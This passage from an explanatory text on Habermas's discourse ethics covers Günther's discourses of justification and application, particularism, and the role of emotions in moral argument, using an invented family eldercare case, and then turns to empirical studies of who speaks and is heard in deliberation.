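Habermas's answer to the second objection was weaker. He said that people have to disregard details while they justify a norm, and that they make up for this with good judgement when they apply it. Moral decisions then depended heavily on this judgement, which he had not explained. Finlayson argues that some of Hegel's objections do apply to discourse ethics, and that Habermas missed this because he misunderstood how they applied to Kant.

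### Should custom or the objector have the last word?

Hegel called the customs and institutions that people share *Sittlichkeit*, usually translated as "ethical life". In his 2019 lecture *Once again*, Habermas (2021) traces the dispute about *Sittlichkeit* to a difference of standpoint. Kant takes the standpoint of someone involved in a conflict, who asks which norm is valid and applies to the conflict. Hegel takes the standpoint of an observer, who asks whether the members of a community can regard their common life as good.

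Imagine a town where daughters have always nursed their parents. An observer may find that the old people are well looked after and that most of the daughters say they are content. Ana, who lives there, asks why her brother never has to do the nursing. For the observer, her complaint is one more fact about how well the town holds together, but the other people in the town owe her an answer.

Habermas agrees with Hegel that most people keep to moral norms only when they live among others they trust. Even citizens who establish a constitution must already trust one another to some extent. But he denies that custom therefore takes priority over justice. The town may ask Ana to put up with the custom for the sake of cohesion only if the request is morally justified. The citizens must judge this themselves and cannot leave it to a philosopher who claims to know better.

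Habermas then uses Marx to criticize Hegel. Hegel saw customs as reasons embodied in institutions, and could not imagine that they might deceive anybody. Marx saw that people with social power can keep good reasons from circulating. The town may praise its devoted daughters so warmly that nobody asks who benefits from their devotion. Habermas also thinks that citizens of a society with several cultures have to develop a shared political culture, partly through struggles against injustice.

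This is a convincing defence of Ana's right to challenge a custom. But even if the town comes to agree that sons and daughters owe their parents the same, people will still disagree about what that requires of a particular son.

### Günther's two kinds of discourse

Habermas had left good judgement unexplained, and the German legal philosopher Klaus Günther replaced it with a second kind of argument. In *The Sense of Appropriateness*, Günther argues that most objections to moral and legal principles are really objections to how people apply them, and he uses this point to defend Kohlberg against Gilligan. He sets out the reasoning more briefly in *Uma concepção normativa de coerência para uma teoria discursiva da argumentação jurídica* (Günther, 2000), the Portuguese version of a 1989 article.

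Günther begins with the ideal of a perfect norm. If people knew everything and had endless time, they could examine every situation in which a norm might apply before accepting it, and would never have to ask later whether it fitted. Since nobody can do this, he expects less of a discourse of justification. He calls a norm valid if everyone could accept the effects of its general observance in circumstances that stay the same from case to case.

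He explains this by comparing two norms, "Keep your promises" and "You may break a promise whenever you gain by it". People can foresee that following either norm will sometimes harm an interest everyone shares. Someone who keeps a promise may be unable to help a friend in an emergency. But this happens only now and then, whereas anyone who uses the second norm lets down someone relying on them. People can therefore accept the first norm and reject the second without imagining every possible case.

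A valid norm applies only *prima facie*, meaning that it gives people a reason to act that they still have to weigh against the rest of the situation. In Günther's example, a man promises to go to Smith's party, then learns that Jones, one of his best friends, is ill and needs help. He cannot defend going to the party just by saying that people ought to keep promises, because Jones can ask why he considered the promise and ignored the illness.

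Deciding whether to go to Jones requires a discourse of application, in which people consider all the features of the situation and every valid norm that bears on it. Under Günther's principle of appropriateness, they should interpret these norms together and follow the one that fits a complete description of the situation. They might say that promising was never meant to stop people from saving a life. The man should go to Jones, though the norm about promises remains valid. Habermas adopted this account and said that the moral point of view fully reaches individual judgements only with the principle of appropriateness.

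### Ben's two duties

Suppose the siblings have accepted the amended Rule 2 and the rule is valid. Ben's share is 600 euros a month, plus one week in eight at his father's house so that Ana can rest. Two years later, doctors find that Ben's three-year-old daughter has a severe disability. She needs speech therapy that costs 600 euros a month, and Ben has to be at home with her. He cannot afford both payments and tells Ana he will stop contributing.

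The family starts with the facts. The Spanish legal theorist Leonor Moral Soriano, in *¿Qué discurso para la moral?*, explains that in Günther's account facts are a matter for empirical inquiry. If Ben's insurance covered the therapy, there would be no conflict over money. They learn that it doesn't, and the therapist says the treatment will do much less good if it starts after the girl turns five.

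They then have to describe the case. Ben describes himself as a father whose child needs everything he has. Ana accepts this but asks why he mentions nothing else. She hired a carer for three mornings a week because she was counting on his 600 euros, and she is already up most nights. Their father adds that he paid for Ben's university.

Anyone who mentions a feature of the situation has to say which valid norm makes it relevant. Ana's contract matters because people should not let down those who have relied on them. Her nights matter because nobody should have to bear the whole burden of another person's care. Ben says that the university fees were a gift and that gifts create no debts. His father cannot name a norm to the contrary, so they leave the fees out. Ana then mentions that their father owns his house, which nobody had considered relevant.

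They use this description to compare the norms. Both "support your elderly parents" and "look after your dependent children" are still valid, so they ask what each is for. One reason for Rule 2 was that old people who cannot look after themselves need somebody's help. Other people can provide some of that help, and some of the money could come from the house. But the little girl has nobody who could take her parents' place, and her therapy can't wait. They also agree that "support" need not mean cash or time spent in the house.

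They judge that Ben should pay for the therapy and stay with his daughter. He should still cover the carer until Ana can change the contract. He should also take their father's night calls by telephone and help him borrow against the house to pay for the mornings. When the therapy ends, Ben will owe his full share again. Chloe remains exempt, because nothing that has happened to Ben changes what her father did to her. If the therapy could wait a year and their father had no house, the same norms might support a different judgement.

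### Who sees what matters?

The discussion went well partly because Ana thought of the house. A discourse of application lets anyone mention a feature of the case, but somebody first has to notice it. Aristotle called the ability to notice such features practical wisdom and thought that people acquire it through experience.

Günther thinks the choice of relevant features is at least partly open to argument. When a person selects some features as relevant, others can ask why he left out the rest, and he has to give reasons. This is a fair reply as long as someone in the conversation can see what the first speaker missed. But if nobody had thought of the house, the siblings could have followed every rule of the discussion without discovering that they had overlooked it.

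Moral Soriano doubts that the account works even when people have noticed everything. Her example comes from Erich Maria Remarque's novel *Arch of Triumph*. Ravic, a doctor who has escaped from a concentration camp, is living in Paris without papers. A beam strikes a woman in the street, and she needs a doctor at once. If Ravic treats her, the police may discover and expel him, and the Gestapo may then catch him. He helps her immediately.

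Two valid norms apply when a man must decide whether to help a badly injured woman at some risk to himself. People should help the badly injured, and they should protect their own safety. If he says that the woman needs help even though he would be at some risk, the first norm fits. If he says that he has to protect himself even though she needs help, the second fits. Each description is consistent with the corresponding norm, so Moral Soriano concludes that coherence is too empty a criterion to show which features of the situation matter most. Günther could add rules for ranking these features, but he rejects this because people would first have to justify the rules, which would return them to a discourse of justification.

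Ben's family had the same difficulty. They could have told an equally coherent story in which he keeps paying for his father's carer and his daughter waits. They decided against it because they were convinced that a child's chance to learn to speak matters more than an old man's house, and that conviction did not come from the principle of appropriateness.

According to Günther, such convictions come from "paradigms", ready-made orderings of norms for typical conflicts, which people share when they share a form of life. This brings back much of what Hegel meant by *Sittlichkeit*. Other societies have ordered these two duties differently. In a Chinese tale from *The Twenty-four Filial Exemplars*, a poor man called Guo Ju decides to bury his small son alive so that his mother will have enough food. As he digs the grave, he finds a pot of gold, which the story presents as heaven's reward for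 his devotion.

Günther allows people to criticise a paradigm by disputing one of its norms or by showing that its ordering of them no longer makes sense of the situations they face. The writer Lu Xun did something similar in a 1926 essay, where he recalled that reading the tale as a boy made him afraid his own father might become a dutiful son. He had looked at the ordering from the position of the child in the hole, as ideal role taking requires. Custom therefore gives people their first idea of how much each duty weighs, and those affected can then challenge it. This gives custom a smaller role than Hegel wanted, but a larger one than Habermas's emphasis on procedure suggests.

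### Does a hard case change the norm?

Robert Alexy made a different objection in 1993, which Moral Soriano reports and largely shares. Alexy says that "One must help an injured person even at risk to oneself" is a new norm, though it looks like a description of Ravic's situation. It does not follow logically from either of the two conflicting norms, so somebody has to justify it. On this view, people who think they are applying a norm are justifying a more specific one.

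Günther's own example of the party supports Alexy. It ends with the rule that you should break a trivial promise to help a friend in an emergency, which anyone could follow in any similar case. Ben's family has likewise accepted a rule like "A son may reduce his support while his disabled child urgently needs the money". That affects elderly parents everywhere who have disabled grandchildren. If it is a norm, then under (U) all of them must be able to accept it, so the agreement of four people in one family is not enough.

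Alexy also questions how Günther limits the first discourse. Günther assumes that people who justify a norm have limited time and knowledge, but he places no limit on who takes part. Alexy replies that participation has to be limited too. Moral Soriano adds that people often learn who is affected only when a case comes up. When the siblings discussed Rule 2, for example, nobody was thinking of disabled grandchildren. Alexy would rather replace the division between justification and application with a distinction between ideal discourse and the real discussions that fall short of it.

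The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer had already argued in the 1980s that moral arguments are mostly about application. Hardly anyone disputes that lying and cruelty are wrong. People disagree about whether a particular remark was a lie, or whether a particular lie was a kindness, and once they see the situation the same way, they often have little left to argue about. Wellmer also thought that (U) was better suited to an ideal world. If everybody gave up violence, nobody would need to defend himself, so a ban on violence without exceptions might pass the test, even though people in the actual world need an exception for self-defense.

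Günther can say that the exception for self-defence arises in application, when someone faces an attacker. But self-defence is so familiar that most people would include it in the norm. An exception first made in application can become part of the norm after enough similar cases. Lawmakers do this on purpose. Günther explains that a legal system settles typical conflicts between norms in advance so that people can predict decisions. McCarthy makes the related criticism that Habermas's distinctions are clear in analysis but depend on one another in practice.

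Günther accepts some movement between the two discourses. If people cannot resolve a conflict by interpreting the norms together, he says, one of the norms may not have been valid, and they should reopen its justification. His distinction also shows, as a list of exceptions might not, that Ben accepts Rule 2 and is asking what it requires of him now. Because he agrees that he owes his father support, he still has to cover the contract, answer the telephone at night and resume his payments later. If he had said that sons owe their parents nothing whenever money is short, he would be disputing the rule, and Ana would need different reasons to answer him.

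It seems best to treat justification and application as two questions that people can ask in the same conversation. They do not have to finish one before starting the other, and deciding how a norm applies may change their view of whether it is justified.

### Could people do without general norms?

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy would ask why Ben's family needed Rule 2 at all. Dancy is a moral particularist, who thinks people can judge well without moral principles. His main argument is that a feature which gives someone a reason in one case may give her none in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it. But if I find out that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks this removes my reason to give it back to you, rather than outweighing it.

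This supports Chloe's case. She says that her father's need gives her no reason to support him, rather than a reason that his abuse outweighs. She accepts that the same need gives Ana a reason. A particularist would tell the family to look carefully at Chloe's history, and later at Ben's daughter, instead of seeking a rule for all families.

Günther considers a similar view, on which each norm is valid for only one case. He objects that people would then face every situation with no valid norms to start from. Dancy can reply that experienced people already know that need, promises and cruelty usually matter, and that they watch for cases where these things matter differently.

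The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that Dancy's examples are compatible with principles. "Return what you have borrowed, unless the lender stole it" covers the case of the library book. Dancy doubts that anybody could complete the list of exceptions. Günther agrees, which is why he gave up the perfect norm. He even says that a norm's meaning changes with each new situation in which people interpret it alongside other norms. He and Dancy therefore differ little about how a wise person would judge Ben's case.

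They differ more about what people can expect of one another beforehand. Ana signed a contract with a carer because she knew what Ben owed. If he could reassess the situation every month, she could not have planned, and he would have been judging his own case with 600 euros at stake. Since Rule 2 is valid, he has to explain to her why it does not apply to him in full, and she can challenge his explanation. Particularists can also tell Ben to give honest reasons, but Ana is better protected if he has to start from a rule they both accepted.

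This answers the charge that discourse ethics has to ignore particular situations. Habermas and Günther can consider every detail that somebody thinks relevant, and they have a good reason to keep general norms as well. But they have not shown that people who follow the procedure will notice the right details or give them the right weight. To do that, the family still needed Ana's remark about the house, and everyone had to be able to see what two lost years would mean to a child who cannot yet speak.

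## What part do emotions play in moral argument?

Ben's relatives needed both information and concern for his daughter to see what two lost years would mean to her. Several critics have said that Habermas leaves no room for such concern. Iris Marion Young wrote in 1985 that his account of language has no place for the feelings that accompany and motivate what people say. Lynn Sanders suggested in 1997 that deliberation shuts out people who speak immoderately or with strong emotion.

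Neblo (2020), in *Impassioned Democracy*, argues that such critics have misread Habermas. Habermas and other theorists of democratic deliberation contrast reason with arbitrary power, rather than with emotion as people do in everyday speech. So the siblings' father abandons reason when he threatens to disinherit somebody, but Chloe does not abandon it by crying. Habermas even began his founding essay of 1983 with a discussion of resentment.

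### Strawson on resentment

He took that discussion from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Strawson asked whether people would have to stop blaming one another if earlier causes determined everything they did. He thought other philosophers had overlooked how much people care how others feel towards them. If a man steps on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more.

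Strawson called resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings and similar responses "reactive attitudes". According to Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, they respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show towards each other and themselves. Resentment of a wrong done to someone else is indignation, and resentment directed at oneself is guilt. People usually give up their resentment when they hear a good excuse. They also suspend it towards someone who cannot take part in ordinary relationships, such as a man with severe delusions, and think instead about how to manage or treat him. Strawson called this the "objective attitude" and doubted that anyone could keep it up towards everybody.

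Habermas uses Strawson against the moral sceptic. A psychologist who only observes Chloe can record that she is angry with her father and explain what caused her anger. To understand it as an accusation, he has to think as someone who could himself wrong people and be answerable to them. Chloe's accusation also implies that her father broke a rule that holds for any parent, and other people can examine that claim. Dora, who adds up welfare, misses this when she counts Chloe's resentment only as a loss of welfare.

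### Feelings as evidence

Habermas then says that feelings seem to play a role in justifying actions similar to the role sense perceptions play in justifying claims of fact. Neblo reports that Habermas put it to him more briefly in private: "Emotion is to practical reason as sense perception is to scientific reason."

Emotions alert people to moral questions, much as perception gives a chemist results to explain. People who felt nothing when they saw a man humiliated would hardly know there was anything to discuss. Feelings can mislead, just as a straight stick can look bent in water, but people can correct feelings as well as perceptions. Suppose Ana is furious because Ben did not ring on their father's birthday, then learns that he spent the night in hospital with his daughter. Her anger may vanish, and if some of it lingers, she will no longer think Ben deserves it.

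In his 1996 text, Habermas says that moral feelings express implicit judgements. Observers feel indignation or contempt, victims feel resentment, and wrongdoers feel shame or guilt. These feelings differ from others because they are connected with obligations, which people can cite as reasons. If Ana is angry with Ben, he can ask what he did to deserve it, but it would be odd to ask the same kind of question about her dislike of cabbage.

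The comparison does not mean that feelings can settle whether a norm is valid. The siblings' father is sincerely indignant whenever Chloe contradicts him. His indignation implies that children must never contradict their parents, a norm that fails as soon as the family examines it. Even a feeling everybody shares can rest on a bad norm. In the town where daughters had always nursed their parents, a daughter who left home might have been as ashamed of herself as her neighbours were of her.

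The comparison has limits. Chemists who disagree about a colour can measure it, but the siblings have no instrument for measuring whether Ana's anger is fair. Habermas also denies that there are independent moral facts for feelings to detect, so he can compare only how people use feelings and perceptions in argument. Still, he treats feelings as more than a signal that something needs discussing. Enough contrary observations can lead chemists to reject a theory. If the comparison holds, people have grounds to reconsider a norm that keeps provoking resentment in those who live under it, however carefully they discussed it beforehand.

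### Empathy and moral judgement

Habermas said more about particular feelings in interviews. In one with Torben Hviid Nielsen, published in *Justification and Application*, he says that people would not recognise some conflicts as moral unless they felt that someone's integrity was threatened. He also says that people need empathy for ideal role taking, because they have to understand lives that at first seem foreign.

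Habermas went further in *Kommunikative Vernunft* (2016), an interview with Hans-Peter Krüger and Christoph Demmerling. Demmerling asked what would remain of morality among beings who could not feel shame, guilt or indignation, and Habermas answered that nothing would. He conceded that he had never treated feelings as a subject in their own right, and that he had perhaps overstressed the cognitive side of discourse ethics because he wanted to resist theories that base morality on feelings.

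He also said that people need empathy to form moral judgements, not just to act on them. Ana might know that Chloe sleeps badly for a week after every visit to their father, but think of this as an inconvenience. Until she has some sense of what those nights are like, she cannot judge whether Chloe could accept Rule 1. Almonacid Díaz, in *Moral Sentiments in Habermas's Discourse Ethics*, similarly concludes that feelings make people sensitive to moral matters and that people cannot apply norms without them. The critics were therefore wrong to say that Habermas excludes emotion, though their mistake is partly understandable because he wrote so little about it.

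### Can people decide anything without feeling?

The American political theorist Sharon Krause raises a more serious objection, that reason alone cannot bring deliberation to a decision. She argues this in *How Deliberation Feels* (2007), a paper she developed into the book *Civil Passions* (2008). She cites research on patients with damage to brain regions involved in feeling, who can compare the advantages and disadvantages of different choices but cannot choose. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, one of her sources, offered such a patient two dates for his next appointment. The man spent the better part of half an hour comparing them, considering his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, the man agreed at once.

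This research is harder to interpret for moral judgement. Damasio's best-known patient, whom he calls Elliot, made ruinous decisions about work and money after an operation for a brain tumour, but he still reasoned normally about Kohlberg's dilemmas. However, Elliot had grown up with ordinary feelings. In 1999 Damasio and his colleagues described two young adults who had suffered similar damage as infants, and both reasoned at Kohlberg's lowest level. Two cases cannot prove much, but together with Elliot's they suggest that a person may need feelings to learn what counts as a moral reason, and may still recognise such reasons after losing some of those feelings.

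Krause also has an argument that does not depend on brain research. A man refuses to use "she" for people in general. After other arguments have failed, a friend tells him he ought to do it because he is a gentleman, and he finds this hard to resist. Noticing an inconsistency is not enough to explain his reaction, since he could have removed it by ceasing to care about being a gentleman, or simply lived with it. Krause concludes that an argument convinces people only if it connects with something they already care about, even if that is only the wish to be consistent.

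Krause then argues that impartiality is a way of feeling. She follows the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), who held that people make moral judgements by feeling approval or disapproval from a general standpoint. To judge Rule 1 this way, Ana would set aside what she stands to gain from it and let herself feel Chloe's dread, Ben's worry about money and their father's fear of being alone. She would discount any feeling that rests on a factual mistake, such as resentment of Chloe for being rich when she isn't. She would also discount feelings that conflict with principles citizens share, such as, in Krause's example, the pain a racist feels about laws against discrimination. If Ana still disapproves of Rule 1, her disapproval is impartial.

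On this view, Ana needs to do more than know what the others feel. Krause imagines an opponent of abortion who puts herself in the place of a pregnant teenager but keeps all her own convictions. The opponent may conclude only that girls should avoid that situation. To reconsider her view, she would have to be moved by what the girl feels.

Habermas can accept that nobody decides without caring about something, and still deny that caring makes a decision right. A mathematician who did not care about the answer would never finish a proof, but her caring is not one of its steps. Krause has a good reply to this comparison, which is that the theorem would be true whether or not anyone cared about it, whereas Habermas does not believe in moral facts of that kind. (U) itself refers to interests and values, so the siblings cannot use it to test a rule until they say what matters to them.

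This shows that moral arguments are about things people care about, but not that people can tell by feeling which of these things should count. Krause excludes the racist's pain by relying on a commitment to equal liberty that she expects American citizens to share. In a country where most citizens believed in white supremacy, the same test could exclude the pain of the people they oppressed. Krause sees this danger and wants citizens to be free to challenge what they supposedly have in common. She also grants that her kind of impartiality may not lead to universal norms. Habermas gives the objectors a firmer basis for their challenge, because they can say that they could never freely accept the shared belief.

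### Knowing what is right and doing it

Ben agreed to take their father's night calls. When his telephone rings at three in the morning for the fourth time that week, he turns it face down. He has not thought of a new argument against answering, and if Ana asked him the next day, he would say he ought to have answered. The reasons that convinced him are still as good, but they motivate him less than his tiredness does.

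This is an example of what Habermas calls a motivational deficit. He admits that without the hope of salvation, good reasons give people only a weak motive to act. In an earlier draft of *Impassioned Democracy*, Neblo makes a similar point about the theory's own argument against sceptics. An egoist caught in a performative contradiction will change his behaviour only if he cares about thinking himself rational.

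Krause thinks Ben needed feeling to reach a decision, while Habermas admits a need for it afterwards, when Ben has to act on that decision. Both could be right. Ben may have been moved as well as persuaded while his exhausted sister sat opposite him, and by three in the morning he may still have been persuaded but no longer moved.

Habermas does not think this counts against (U), since a rule can be valid even if people break it. He thinks the motive to follow rules has to come from growing up in ways of life that teach people to feel guilty when they let others down, and that the law can add penalties where guilt is not enough. This is reasonable, but it means that discourse ethics depends on feelings that people do not acquire by arguing. When some people lack the motive, those who do follow the rules are affected too, as when Ben ignores his telephone and their father rings Ana instead.

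### Feeling for those nearby

Stronger feelings might have got Ben to the telephone, but they can also make people unfair. In the 2016 interview, Habermas says that feelings suit our relations with people close to us and cannot have driven moral progress. In his account, people gradually extended their obligations from small family bands to tribes, states and religious communities, and finally to all persons, including future generations. They did this by learning to see things from more points of view and generalising their norms after bloody conflicts. As norms become more abstract, they conflict more easily with people's spontaneous feelings.

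That is a broad reading of history, but psychologists have found evidence of the bias he describes. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) told students about Sheri, an invented ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment to make her remaining life more comfortable. The students could move her ahead of other children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her ahead, compared with about three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt. In a companion experiment, people who favoured someone out of empathy agreed that this was less fair. In a small study by Grit Hein and colleagues (2010), football fans were more willing to take painful shocks to spare a supporter of their own team than to spare a rival supporter.

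The people in Batson's companion experiment could still tell what was fair, which supports Habermas's view that empathy should not be the final test of what is right. But they acted unfairly anyway, which illustrates the motivational deficit. Batson's students heard only from Sheri. If they had also listened to the other children, they might have felt for several of them at once, as both ideal role taking and Krause's general standpoint require.

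Krause adds that powerful people tend to know little about the lives of those with less power, and she sees equal political rights and open protest as ways to make the powerful listen. Being near people is not enough to make someone aware of their lives, since, as Neblo points out, those who pass the homeless every day may stop noticing them.

But nobody can listen to everyone a general rule affects, so the siblings also need a principle such as (U) so that they don't forget people for whom they feel little or nothing.

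### Feelings that nobody can yet explain

Neblo defines emotions as felt evaluations of a situation that motivate action, and identifies twelve roles for them in deliberation. The table illustrates each role with an invented example from the siblings' case.

| Role | What the emotion does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Alerts someone to a moral problem | Ana worries about her father's uneaten dinners |
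| Motive to deliberate | Gets people talking | She calls a family meeting |
| Input | Provides material for reasons | Chloe's dread leads to an argument about what victims owe |
| Output | Helps people judge whether a reason captures the feeling | Chloe is relieved when Ana finds the right words |
| Untranslated input | Counts without further argument | Ana loves her father |
| Background | Draws attention to unspoken habits | Ana is annoyed that Ben keeps interrupting her |
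| Enabling condition | Helps people see one another's positions | Ben feels for Ana after a bad night |
| Cross-check | Suggests that an agreement may be faulty | Chloe feels uneasy after saying yes |
| Summary | Stands in for reasons people once accepted | Ben is ashamed of missing a payment |
| Application | Helps fit norms to a case | Concern for Ben's daughter directs attention to her therapy |
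| Motive to act | Gets people to follow a norm | Guilt makes Ben answer the telephone |
| Struggle for recognition | Helps excluded people demand a hearing | Chloe is indignant that the family met without her |

In an earlier draft, Neblo attributes five of these roles to Habermas himself. Habermas can easily accept most of the others, because people can put a feeling into words and then examine what it implies.

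Habermas has more difficulty accounting for emotions that people haven't translated into arguments. Neblo borrows Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or somebody else from drowning. If the man stops to ask whether he may choose his wife, he has had "one thought too many". Habermas could reply that everyone would accept a norm allowing people to save those they love. That would show the man did nothing wrong, but his reason for jumping into the water was that she was his wife, not that a norm allowed it.

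The cross-check raises a bigger difficulty. Suppose the family adds to Rule 2 that anyone who wants an exemption must give evidence of the wrong at a hearing. Everyone has been patient, nobody has made a threat, and Chloe cannot find a fault in the argument, so she agrees. The next morning she feels sick about it. Habermas wants participants to answer yes or no only because of the reasons given, and she has no reason to offer. Neblo would let her withhold consent for now. He cites William Rehg, who thinks such feelings can mark the limit of what people can put into words. A few weeks later, Chloe might realise that her father would be allowed to question her at the hearing. She would then have a good objection, and her unease would have been the first sign of it.

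But Ben is uneasy too, about paying part of Chloe's share, and he may just dislike parting with money. If the family had to drop every proposal that made somebody uneasy, any member could block any rule without explaining why. It would be sensible to give both of them time and help them explain their unease, but the family will have to decide at some point, perhaps before either has managed to. Habermas lets feelings count in an argument once somebody has turned them into reasons, and his view is still open to the objection that some people are better at this than others. Chloe learned as a child to keep quiet about what her father did, so she will probably find it harder than Ben to explain what is wrong.

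## What happens when real people deliberate?

Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders feared that many citizens would have Chloe's difficulty in any public discussion. In "Communication and the Other" (1996), Young argued that deliberation, as theorists usually describe it, rewards calm, general and orderly speech, which is how barristers and managers speak at work. If a cleaner loses her temper, or talks about her own street while the others are discussing housing policy, they may listen politely and then carry on as if she had said nothing. Sanders added in "Against Deliberation" (1997) that people with the least practice at sounding reasonable tend to be those who already have the least power.

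Young later distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, which lets them in but denies them a real hearing. Chambers, who had written about the Seneca peace camp, considers this distinction a small but very important contribution to democratic theory. The rules Habermas took from Alexy mainly address external exclusion.

Young wanted deliberation to include greeting, rhetoric and narrative as well as argument. Greeting covers the courtesies people use to acknowledge one another before they disagree, such as asking after someone's health. Rhetoric is speech that suits a particular audience and occasion, and it includes jokes, images and open anger. Narrative helps people explain a situation to those who have never been in it. In Young's example, students who use wheelchairs ask their university to spend money on access and describe the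 obstacles they meet on an ordinary day. *Elements of communicative democracy*, a college course page from Internet: Knowledge and Community, quotes her as saying that these forms "supplement argument", so she did not mean them to replace it.

Habermas can accept much of this, since a story can contain a reason. But Young and Sanders also predicted who would speak and who would be listened to, and researchers have since tested that prediction.

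### Who does the talking?

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 people into 94 groups of five. Each group had to choose the most just way to divide money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. The group could let everyone keep their own earnings, guarantee a minimum income, or share everything equally. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups with zero to five women, and rolled dice to determine whether each group needed a majority or a unanimous vote. The discussions lasted 25 minutes on average. The table shows the percentage of the group's talk by the average man and the average woman. If everyone had talked equally, each figure would be 20.

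| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 | 13.0 | 20.5 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 16.3 | 24.0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 17.8 |

Men spoke significantly more than women in five of the eight kinds of mixed group, and women never spoke significantly more than men. But the gap depended on the voting rule. Under majority rule, four men can ignore the only woman and still win the vote. Under unanimity, they need her agreement, so they have a reason to find out what she thinks. In groups with one or two women, the gap under unanimity was too small to distinguish from chance. Unanimity also protects a man who is alone among four women, and men in that position took up almost 29 per cent of the conversation.

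After the discussion, each person named the most influential member of the group. Where women were in the minority, a woman came top or tied for top in 13 per cent of groups under majority rule and 25 per cent under unanimity, compared with about 30 per cent expected if sex made no difference. Where women were in the majority, the figures were 73 per cent under majority rule and 53 per cent under unanimity, compared with an expected 70 per cent or so. People who talked more seemed more influential to the others. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, also looked at interruptions. When women were in the minority under majority rule, the interruptions they received were more often negative than positive, and these women lost influence both in other people's eyes and in their own.

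Habermas asks for an equal *chance* to contribute, and nobody in these groups forbade women to speak. But the voting rule was assigned at random, so the women under majority rule were presumably no shyer than the others. This counts against the defense that the quiet women simply preferred to listen. The researchers also checked whether women kept quiet because somebody had already stated their view, and found that this did not explain the gap.

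The experiment had only six to ten groups for each combination of rule and numbers, all the participants were white and non-Hispanic, and nobody moderated the discussion. Organised public forums usually have a moderator, and Polletta and Chen (2011), in *Gender and Public Talk*, found that women took part in them as equals. They attribute this to the people who run the forums, who encourage listening and cooperation and many of whom come from mostly female professions. So the prediction seems to hold under some norms of discussion but not others, and organisers can choose which norms to promote.

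Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, compared participation by sex, race and education in 9,810 speeches by 664 young Americans at an online deliberative poll in 2021. In this format, designed by the American political scientist James Fishkin, participants answer a survey, receive balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Other things being equal, men spoke for 34 per cent longer than women on the first day and 54 per cent longer on the second. White participants spoke for about a quarter longer than others. Participants with less education than the typical undergraduate were much more likely to say nothing on the first day, but those who spoke on the second day went on for longer than the undergraduates.

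These are averages, and most of the variation in how much people spoke had nothing to do with sex, race or schooling. Kim's model, which also took account of the groups people sat in, explained only 6 per cent of the variation in speaking time on one day and 9 per cent on the other. Most participants were students the organisers had recruited through their colleges, so the results may not hold for the general public.

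Even equal speaking time would not ensure that participants are heard equally. Lupia and Norton argue that participants cannot "unsee" one another's bodies, and that what they see affects how they understand what they hear. Kim cites an experiment by Edana Beauvais (2021) in which the same arguments carried less authority when they seemed to come from a woman.

### Scoring a speech by Habermas's criteria

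Researchers often use the Discourse Quality Index to judge what people say when they deliberate. Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced it in 2003 to study parliamentary debates, and took its criteria from Habermas's discourse ethics. Coders read a transcript and score each speech on whether the speaker could take part freely, whether she gave reasons and linked them to her conclusion, and whether she appealed to the common good or only to her own group's interests. They also score her respect for other people and their arguments, and whether she proposed something that might bring the two sides together. They don't score sincerity, which Habermas also requires, because nobody can judge it from a transcript.

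According to Kim, the latest version of the index accepts a story as a justification, as Young would wish. It rates reasoning from 1, for no reason, to 6, for two or more logically linked reasons. Kim objects that one strong argument may be worth more than several weak ones. Chloe's single argument, that her father had forfeited his claim on her, could score lower than two weak excuses from Ben.

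Marlène Gerber and colleagues (2018) applied the index to Europolis, a deliberative poll in Brussels in 2009 at which citizens from across the European Union discussed immigration and climate change. A few participants did well on every criterion, so ordinary people can meet such standards. But working-class participants scored lower than others. Kim reports that they lost points mainly because they said less about the common good, not because they failed to give reasons.

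This result is hard to interpret. Young, in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, objects to the idea that citizens must set aside their particular attachments before they can deliberate. If a builder says that immigration has cut his wages, a coder may mark him down for talking about his own group. Yet (U) requires people to consider how a norm affects each person's interests, so he has contributed the kind of information Habermas wants, even though he may be wrong about his wages and still has to listen to the migrants. His low score may therefore reflect the way the index is designed more than how well he deliberates.

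### Stories about Lower Manhattan

In the summer of 2002, organisers invited New Yorkers to discuss what should happen to the site of the World Trade Center. In "Is Telling Stories Good for Democracy?", Francesca Polletta and John Lee (2006) studied twelve of the online discussion groups and compared claims people made through stories with claims they made in other ways.

They found that stories helped people put forward unfamiliar views and find unexpected agreement, partly because a story can have more than one moral. Suppose a woman says her late husband bought lunch from the same street vendor every day. One listener may conclude that the site needs a memorial, another that it needs small shops. Both can respond to her warmly, and they may come up with a plan that includes a memorial and shops. If she had begun by demanding a memorial, the second listener would have had to oppose her.

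Young's remedy therefore did some good, but the prejudice she had identified reappeared in participants' views of when stories were appropriate. They thought stories suited personal experience better than technical questions or policy, and told fewer of them when discussing the latter two. People with a story to tell could easily fall silent when the discussion reached the decisions that would affect them.

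Polletta (2007), in *Just Talk*, studied how participants understood what they were doing and found that their ideas of good discussion differed from the organisers'. The participants saw less conflict than theorists do between deliberating and pressing for a cause, and their ideas of good discussion helped them work out their opinions and reach agreement.

This falls short of what Habermas means by agreement, because two people who draw different lessons from the widow's story may agree on a plan without sharing a reason for it. Their agreement is better than a truce, because each has listened to her and considered her loss, but they still have to discuss what the plan is for to know whether they agree in his sense.

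### Do people change their minds for good reasons?

People who deliberate often change their views. In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. The voters discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people stayed at home and answered the same questions at the same times, so a change in opinion caused by the news would show up in both groups.

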